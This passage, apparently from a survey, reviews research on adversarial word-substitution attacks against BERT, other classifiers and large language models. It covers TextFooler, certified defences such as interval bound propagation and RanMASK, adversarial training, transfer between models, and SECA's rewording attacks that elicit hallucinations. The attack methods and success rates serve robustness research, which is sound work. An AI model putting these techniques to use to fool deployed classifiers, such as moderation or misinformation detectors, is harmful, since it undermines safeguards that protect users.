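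The last row shows that the adversarial examples are fragile. Even with ordinary training, replacing 40% of the words at random usually restores the correct prediction. Hiding 5% of the word pieces reversed up to 63% of the attacks on AG News. This makes sense if most examples lie just across the decision boundary, since the attack stops as soon as the prediction changes.

The figures of 3.93% and 4.37% need caution because Hauser and colleagues ran the attack on the classifier alone, then checked whether the resulting texts still fooled the classifier with eight copies. A real attacker would query the whole system and look for texts that survive the copying. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect such an attack to remain difficult because the random copies make it harder to find the right words to replace.

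Results in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) suggest that old adversarial examples are a much easier test than new ones. Yoo and Qi tested an adversarially trained BERT on 1,000 altered film reviews with which TextFooler had fooled an ordinary BERT, and it classified 94% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler afresh on the trained model, the attack succeeded on 66% of the reviews.

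### Guarantees for a fixed list of words

To prove that a classifier withstands every combination of replacements from a fixed list, Jia and colleagues couldn't test the combinations one by one, because the median IMDB review has about 10³¹ of them. Their method, interval bound propagation, works with ranges of numbers instead:

1. List up to eight close neighbours for each word in the text.
2. For each entry of the word's vector, note the lowest and highest value among the word and its neighbours. These ranges form a box that contains all their vectors.
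3. Go through the network layer by layer and calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could produce from inputs in the box.
4. At the output, check whether the correct class wins even in the worst case. If it does, no combination of listed replacements can change the prediction.

Suppose a word and its two neighbours have the vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4). The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first entry and from 1 to 4 in the second. A unit that computes 2x − y gives 0, 5 and 0 for the three words, but the box allows anything from 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 to 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The proof has to allow for −2 even though no word produces it, so it can fail on a text that is safe.

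Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss (the penalty for wrong answers) and the worst-case loss from the ranges. They began with small boxes and enlarged them during training. Their best network on IMDB, a convolutional one, was provably right on 74.2% of the reviews under every listed combination of replacements, and it got 75.0% right under the genetic attack. The true share that withstands every combination must lie between these figures. Under the same attack, the ordinary network got 7.9% right, and one trained on random replacements got 35.2% right.

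The guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. It also nearly eliminated errors that required many changed words, so the attack almost always either fooled the network with a couple of replacements or failed.

The proof covers only the listed words in the tested sentences. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested nearby sentences too. They changed up to six words in a film-review sentence, without having to keep its meaning, and then checked whether one swap from the list changed the prediction. They tested a convolutional network and a small transformer with this kind of training. For each network, they found a nearby sentence where one swap changed the prediction for 96% of the test examples, usually after changing only one or two words. In one case, they changed "grease" to "musicals" in a review of "a bad high school production of grease". Replacing "bad"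 with "unhealthy" then turned the prediction positive.

The search only has to find one sentence that fools the network among a great many, so 96% doesn't mean that the networks usually fail. "Unhealthy" is also a strange synonym for "bad" in a theatre review. When people labelled the sentences before and after the swap, the sentiment stayed the same in 71% of the cases Zhang and colleagues constructed. Most of the failures therefore look real, but some come from poor synonyms in the list.

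### Guarantees for a number of changes

RanMASK, a defence from 2021, makes many copies of a text, hides a random selection of words in each, classifies the copies and combines the results. One version combines them by voting, with one vote per copy. The method assumes that an attacker changes only a few words in the text, but it makes no assumption about which replacements the attacker will use. Its guarantee is therefore a lower bound on the robustness radius, which is the number of words that can be changed without changing the classification.

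The guarantee comes from counting the copies in which every changed word is hidden, because those are identical to copies of the original text. Take a 44-word news item, and let each copy show only four words, which hides about 90%. If the attacker changed d words, the share of copies that show none of them is

C(44 − d, 4) / C(44, 4)

For two changed words this is 0.82, so the attack can affect at most 18% of the votes. If 80% of the votes on the original were correct, at least 62% must still be correct, and the prediction does not change. With five changed words the attack can affect 39% of the votes, which could leave only 41% correct, so the guarantee no longer holds. In practice a program can only sample the copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

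Hiding so many words lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 94.5% to 91.7% on AG News in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The guarantee also covers any replacement, so if two changes can't affect the prediction, replacing "good" with "bad" can't affect it either, even where the correct label changes. Limiting the number of changes without setting a standard for the replacements can therefore favor classifiers that ignore meaning.

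### The effect of sharing the attacker's word list

Defences that depend on a synonym list require the defender to guess the attacker's list. SAFER is similar to RanMASK but replaces random words with listed synonyms instead of masking them. DNE and ASCC train the classifier on adversarial points in the region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms. This region is tighter than a box around the same vectors, but the training doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

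Li and colleagues tested these three on BERT with AG News. The attacker took synonyms from counter-fitted vectors. The defender used either the same list or one from ordinary GloVe vectors. This is the accuracy left after TextFooler:

| Defence | Separate lists | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

Undefended BERT kept 19.1%, so SAFER and DNE lose more than half of their improvement over it when the attacker and defender use different lists instead of a shared one. The lists still overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms.

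Li and colleagues recommend testing defences without access to the attacker's word list, since nobody can control which words a real attacker uses. By that standard, the results from Jia and colleagues favour the defence because the attack used the same neighbours as the training. The results from Hauser and colleagues also favour the defence, because they always set it to the attack's word-level threshold. Sharing a list would matter less if lists held only true synonyms, because two good lists would then mostly agree. When most of the listed words are not synonyms, a defender partly learns which words one particular set of vectors places close together.

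### The best defence in the 2021 comparison

Li and colleagues also compared eleven defences, applying the same limits to every attack. The table shows accuracy after attack for some of them, with separate word lists.

| Defence | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
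| SAFER | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ came first in five of six tests, which covered three attacks. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where six other defences did better than FreeLB++.

FreeLB, the older method behind it, needs no word list. During training it shifts the word vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, repeats this for several steps, and trains on the shifted vectors. A cap normally keeps the total shift very small. Li and colleagues removed the cap and took more steps, 30 on AG News. With steps of length α, t steps can move a vector by at most tα, so the number of steps now limits the shift. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, to 95.1%.

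This result gives some support to the explanation that the attacks succeed because the input is unfamiliar. FreeLB++ trains the model on altered versions of the training words' vectors, without indicating which words are synonyms, and this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 51.5%. But nearby vectors often belong to related words, so the training may teach the model something about synonyms indirectly.

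For SAFER and RanMASK, the table uses averages of the raw scores. Counting votes instead raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%, but Li and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The model nearly always predicts the same label for all the copies, so replacing one word rarely changes the vote count, and a score-based attack has no information about which words to replace. A hard-label attack would be a fairer test because it doesn't need that information.

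### The disagreement about adversarial training

Adversarial training means running an attack on the training texts and adding its outputs, with the correct labels, to the training data. Jin and colleagues reported in 2019 that this made models more robust, though Alzantot and colleagues had found no effect a year earlier.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT on MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training sentences, while their own stricter attack, TFAdjusted, produced 825. They trained five models on each enlarged dataset and five on the original, ran both attacks on every model, and found no significant change in robustness. Results varied a lot between models that differed only in their random starting point. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model of each kind and seen an improvement by chance.

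Yoo and Qi then reported large gains from a method they named A2T. It generates new examples before each pass through the data, so that they target the model as it currently is, and it uses a fast attack with strict similarity limits. These are the success rates against BERT before and after such training:

| Dataset | A2T's own attack: before | A2T's own attack: after | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after |
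|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% | 12.7% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| MR | 20.9% | 13.2% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp | 25.4% | 11.5% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI | 53.3% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

The papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On MR, the dataset that Morris and colleagues used, A2T made almost no difference against TextFooler either. A2T's large gains are against its own attack, whose replacements resemble those in the training data. TextFooler's looser limits allow many words that did not appear in training. Many of those words also change the meaning, so a classifier that resisted them all would have to ignore some changes that matter.

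The effect of training on adversarial examples also depends on the dataset. When Hauser and colleagues added TextFooler's outputs for the whole training set, the attack's success rate fell from 84.99% to 56.20% on AG News but rose from 90.47% to 95.12% on Yelp. They suspect that Yelp's examples are less useful for training because the attack needs fewer changes there. Creating examples during training lowered the success rate on AG News to 34.54%, compared with 52.37% for random neighbours, but took 160 hours instead of five and a half.

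Dong and colleagues argue that another obstacle is that adversarial training makes BERT forget useful features from pre-training. They found that the model's parameters moved steadily away from their pre-trained values during training, and moved further when they put more weight on robustness. Their method rewards the model for keeping its output informative about what the original pre-trained model would produce for the same text. On IMDB, plain adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 38.1% to 74.8%, and their method raised it to 77.2%. Even if forgetting is real, correcting it added little to the gain from adversarial training.

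### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on guarantees has tried to replace boxes with limits on how sharply a network can react. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit the network's first derivatives, which measure how fast an output changes as the input changes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit the second derivatives, which measure how fast that rate itself changes. If a replacement shifts entry j of the input by δⱼ, an output F can change by at most

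Σ Mⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

where M and T hold the largest possible first and second derivatives. Training adds a penalty for large values of either. The second sum covers pairs of entries, so it matters most when several replacements act together.

The experiments used a convolutional network and an LSTM, and allowed each word to be replaced by any of its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5. The main reported result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo questions, 23.4 points above the 2025 method. That figure is the accuracy under a single attack, not a proven minimum like the 74.2% from Jia and colleagues. It also counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, and clean accuracy had dropped from 72.6% to 63.3%. As a share of all texts, accuracy after the attack is about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57%.

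The same conversion gives 49% for the 2025 method, which cuts S-GBT's lead to about eight points. On IMDB, the order reverses for the convolutional network, with 73% for S-GBT and 76% for the 2025 method. Even this comparison may favour S-GBT. Every other defence in the comparison has a lower accuracy under attack than its clean accuracy, which would fit if Bouri and colleagues measured accuracy under attack as a share of all texts. If so, the 2025 method's 67.3% on Yahoo needs no conversion and is ten points ahead of S-GBT.

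*RTD-Guard* (2026) instead tries to detect altered texts by looking for replaced words, which makes sense if most replacements are rare or out of place. A detector doesn't change the classifier, so it doesn't help with replacements that look ordinary.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) extends adversarial training to models that rank search results or score a chatbot's answers. Training against small changes to the text did not reliably protect these models from attacks that insert extra content, and stronger training was sometimes associated with weaker protection. Training on paraphrases helped only a little and inconsistently.

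## How far the results on BERT carry over to other models

Word substitution also fools networks older than BERT and much larger language models, though at different rates. Comparing two models' rates shows which is more robust only if the attack and its limits were the same for both.

### Older networks under the same attack

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, so the differences here come from the models:

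| Dataset | Convolutional: accuracy left | Words changed | LSTM: accuracy left | Words changed | BERT: accuracy left | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp | 1.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| MR | 2.8% | 14.3% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| AG News | 1.5% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 22.0% |

In an IMDB review of average length, the attack changed about eight words for the convolutional network, 11 for the LSTM and 13 for BERT. The three models had almost the same clean accuracy on IMDB (89.2%, 89.8% and 90.9%), so clean accuracy alone doesn't explain why the attack changed more words for BERT.

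The texts that fooled BERT were also less similar to the originals. On AG News, their average similarity was 0.57, compared with 0.63 for the LSTM and 0.76 for the convolutional network. A limit on how far each finished text could differ from its original would therefore probably have widened BERT's lead.

BERT's lead did not extend to SNLI, where attacks left it with 4.0% accuracy, compared with 3.5% for InferSent and 5.1% for ESIM, two older entailment networks. A better model does not help when a loose synonym changes the correct answer, as it easily can in such short sentences.

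In 2026, Singh and colleagues compared the same three kinds of classifier under BAE, A2T and their own attack, GAversary. BERT kept the highest accuracy in all six combinations of attack and dataset, though in one of them only because it had started higher. In that case, A2T on AG News, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 82.9% for BERT and from 91.6% to 82.2% for the convolutional network, so the attack had a higher success rate against BERT (12.9%) than against the convolutional network (10.2%).

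The attack mattered more than the model. On MR, BERT kept 59.8% under A2T and 19.5% under GAversary, which has no similarity limit. Under any one attack, BERT differed from each of the other networks by at most 21 points.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) counted the words changed in each successful attack, and most attacks changed only one. Successes with one to three changes were most common against an LSTM, then BERT, then RoBERTa. With four or more changes, the order reversed. The paper interprets this as a sign that robust models need more extensive changes. The reversal is partly due to the way successes are counted, since a text that fools the LSTM after one change can't also be counted among those that needed four.

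### Transfer between models

An adversarial example transfers if it was built against one model and also fools another. Transfer would let an attacker who can't query the target prepare texts on a different model. Jin and colleagues collected the texts that had fooled one model and measured the accuracy of the others on them, so a lower figure means more transfer. On IMDB:

| Built against | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
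|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| LSTM | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |

On SNLI:

| Built against | InferSent | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | – | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| ESIM | 49.4% | – | 59.3% |
| BERT | 58.2% | 54.6% | – |

BERT correctly classified about 88% to 90% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the older networks, close to its clean accuracy. A direct attack reduced its accuracy to 13.6%. Most of these examples seem to depend on the model that the attack queried.

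Transfer was much stronger on SNLI, where the models' answers were marked wrong on between 32% and 51% of the altered texts. Some of those answers may be right, because a replacement can change the correct answer, and every good model should then change its answer too. People's labels changed on about 15% of the texts, which could explain some of the transfer but not all of it.

Jin and colleagues also concluded that texts built against BERT transfer best, because BERT is the most accurate model, but their figures don't support this. The convolutional network made more mistakes on texts built against the LSTM than on those built against BERT, and InferSent made more on texts built against ESIM.

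Later papers disagree about which task transfers more. Li and colleagues, using BERT-Attack, also found more transfer in entailment than in classification. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) has the opposite result. Its Yelp texts built against BERT left an LSTM with 52.5% accuracy, while its MNLI texts left ESIM with 65.1%. (The paper describes this as consistent with Jin and colleagues, which it isn't.)

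The search method has a smaller effect on how well attacks transfer between models. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) compared two search methods that used the same kind of candidate words. On IMDB texts altered to fool an LSTM, BERT's accuracy was 80.7% with one method and 77.5% with the other.

Related models share more weaknesses. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) grouped BERT with RoBERTa and ALBERT, and found that adversarial examples transferred better within a group than between groups. The BERT group was also the hardest to fool with examples from other groups.

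Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label texts with which their attack, LBA, had fooled BERT. They did this to check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, but it also tests whether the attack transfers from BERT to a much larger model. GPT-4o gave the original label to 94.7% of the Yelp texts, 91.9% of the IMDB texts and 87.4% of the AG News texts, all within four points of its accuracy on unaltered texts. On MR, its accuracy fell from 91.5% before the attack to 66.2%.

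The MR figure may overstate how well the attack transfers, because GPT-4o probably made most of its "mistakes" on reviews whose sentiment was no longer clear to people either. Ten volunteers labelled samples from the same attack and chose the original label for 70.4% of the MR texts. Across five attacks on MR and IMDB, GPT-4o's accuracy was always within about four percentage points of theirs. The comparison isn't exact, since the volunteers' samples were small and came from attacks with a larger query budget.

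### RoBERTa and fine-tuned generative models

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which turn a text into vectors. Generative models such as GPT-2 predict the next word, but researchers can also fine-tune them as classifiers. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) did this with 600 training examples for each of three tasks: detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They then ran TextFooler with its usual sentence-level check. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack for six of their ten models.

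| Model | Parameters | Hate speech | Political bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 77.5% → 34.2% | 69.0% → 29.0% | 76.8% → 29.3% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 79.5% → 40.2% | 68.0% → 37.2% | 80.7% → 25.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 82.5% → 47.8% | 70.8% → 40.3% | 80.7% → 21.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 79.8% → 36.7% | 65.0% → 29.2% | 76.3% → 28.3% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 83.3% → 46.3% | 74.5% → 18.5% | 80.3% → 21.8% |
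| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 76.5% → 36.0% | 70.3% → 12.3% | 78.8% → 16.8% |

Every model faced the same attack, so the similarity limits don't explain why some were more robust than others. No model was consistently the most robust. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT on two tasks and less robust on the third, while Phi-2 did well on hate speech and badly on political bias.

Larger models weren't more resistant to the attacks either. Averaged over the three tasks and two attacks (TextFooler and A2T), the success rate was about 40% to 49% against the seven smaller models and 49% to 56% against the three largest. The largest models were also fine-tuned differently, with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set. This difference could explain their slightly worse results.

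Training history can matter as much as the choice of model. Turbal and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on 12,000 examples of one task before the 600 examples of another. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on political bias before gender bias, its accuracy on gender bias under TextFooler fell from 25.7% to 17.2%, while its clean accuracy dropped by only two points. The extra stage raised the attack success rate in every such run with RoBERTa, but in only 42% of the runs with Phi-2.

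This makes it risky to assign one robustness figure to a model. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) predicts that results for fine-tuned BERT will also apply to other systems built on BERT. It is reasonable to expect those systems to be vulnerable too, but the percentages may differ a lot. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports success rates from 30% to 78% for attacks on twenty widely used open classifiers, with TextFooler and PWWS the most effective.

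### Language models that classify on request

A large language model can also classify text without fine-tuning, by following an instruction in its prompt. Formento and colleagues attacked two such models in 2025, changing at most five words and requiring an angular similarity of at least 0.84, TextFooler's usual limit. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | StrategyQA |
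|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.6% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 43.1% | 60.2% → 32.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 87.9% → 71.8% | 66.0% → 40.8% | 59.9% → 36.2% |

Llama's 43.1% on AG News is not evidence that it is more robust than BERT, which kept 19.1% under TextFooler in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues. Both tests required a similarity of 0.84, but the attack on BERT could change about 13 words instead of five, try 50 candidates for each instead of ten, and use BERT's scores. Llama was also a far worse news classifier before the attack.

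The attack also chooses poor substitutes when the target is Llama. For example, it changed a review's description of a film from "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama's answer went from positive to negative.

A careful search still matters too. Formento and colleagues tried an older method that uses a language model to make the substitutions, without a search guided by the results. It succeeded against Llama on 2.2% of the SST-2 sentences and 0.3% of the news items.

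Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the same hard-label attacks on BERT and on three prompted models, with the same small query budgets (50 per text on MR and 200 on Yelp). These are the results for LBA, with success rates rounded:

| Target | MR: success | MR: words changed | MR: similarity | Yelp: success | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
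| BERT | 91% | 14.0% | 0.85 | 97% | 8.2% | 0.93 |
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) | 90% | 14.9% | 0.83 | 63% | 12.9% | 0.88 |
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 97% | 11.4% | 0.87 | 75% | 9.8% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, mini version | 72% | 19.8% | 0.79 | 51% | 22.3% | 0.77 |

LBA had to change about 34 words in a Yelp review of average length to fool the small version of GPT-4o, compared with 12 for BERT, and this difference does come from the models. LBA favored similar texts but did not require a minimum similarity. The average Yelp text that fooled GPT-4o would fall below a whole-text minimum of 0.878, while the average one that fooled BERT would meet it, so a limit would probably increase GPT-4o's advantage.

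Vicuna, though, was easier to fool than BERT on MR and did worse than LLaMA 2 at the same size, so large language models are not always more robust. The prompted models did better on Yelp, possibly because they had not been fine-tuned to link particular words with a label, so unfamiliar synonyms affected them less. Nobody has tested that directly, and none of these experiments covers a model close to the strongest of late 2026.

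### When the output is free text

A model that writes free text can express one correct answer in many ways, so a changed output, unlike a change in a classifier's label, is not evidence of an error. An attack on such a model needs a separate test of whether the new answer is wrong. It also needs a strict test of the input, because a small change to a question can change the correct answer.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, from 2026, has a test for each. Its attacks reword a question about a given document, and the error they look for is an intrinsic hallucination, an answer that isn't faithful to the document. Write q for the original question and q′ for the new one. They count as equivalent if each entails the other:

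Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) and Entail(q′ ⇒ q)

For instance, "Which films did she direct?" and "Which films did she direct in the 1990s?" should not count as equivalent, because an answer to the second may leave out films that belong in an answer to the first. A language model judges whether the two questions are equivalent and whether each answer is faithful. The attack succeeds if the questions are equivalent, the original answer was faithful, and the new one is not. The success rate is the share of originally faithful answers for which the attack succeeds.

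SECA, the strongest attack on commercial models, uses a language model to propose rewordings and discards any that aren't equivalent to the original. From the rest, it keeps the one whose answer a judge scores as most hallucinated. The table gives the share of faithful answers before and after the attack, with at most 100 questions per dataset.

| Model | FailSafeQA (financial documents) | ANAH-v2 (general topics) | FaithEval (documents with false statements) |
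|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94% → 72% | 100% → 76% | 72% → 22% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96% → 82% | 100% → 90% | 92% → 38% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 100% → 84% | 100% → 86% | 86% → 48% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 98% → 46% | 100% → 60% | 82% → 36% |

The main result, GPT-5-mini's fall from 72% to 22% on FaithEval, comes from an unusually hard setting because the documents deliberately contradict common knowledge and the model has to follow them anyway. On the other two datasets, GPT-5-mini lost 22 and 24 points. Among the open Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters), larger ones answered more questions faithfully but were not consistently harder to attack.

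After-attack accuracy no longer equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, because rewording can also turn a bad answer into a good one. A second rewriting attack, PAIR, succeeded on 50% of the FaithEval questions that GPT-5-nano had answered faithfully. The model scored 84% before the attack, so the formula gives 42%, but its score after the attack was 50%.

The method closest to a word-substitution attack, a version of AutoDAN that replaced single words with synonyms, succeeded on at most 11% of the questions for each of five open models. A version of SECA with the same goal, making the model reply "Unable to answer", reached 61% by rewording whole questions. This fits the results on BERT, where strict similarity limits left word-substitution attacks with few options.

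Some of SECA's successes are not fabricated answers. In 56% of its successes against the open models and 23% of those against the commercial models, the model refused, hedged or said that it lacked information, which is what the attack aimed for. A classifier sorted the models' failures into five kinds, and a failure could belong to several. For the commercial models, the five shares add up to only 81%, so at least 19% of the failures fitted none of the kinds. Some of those answers may have been acceptable.

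The two people who checked the judge agreed with it more closely on whether an answer was hallucinated (kappas of 0.80 and 0.86) than on whether two questions were equivalent. Even with free-text answers, it was harder to judge whether the attack had preserved the meaning of the input.
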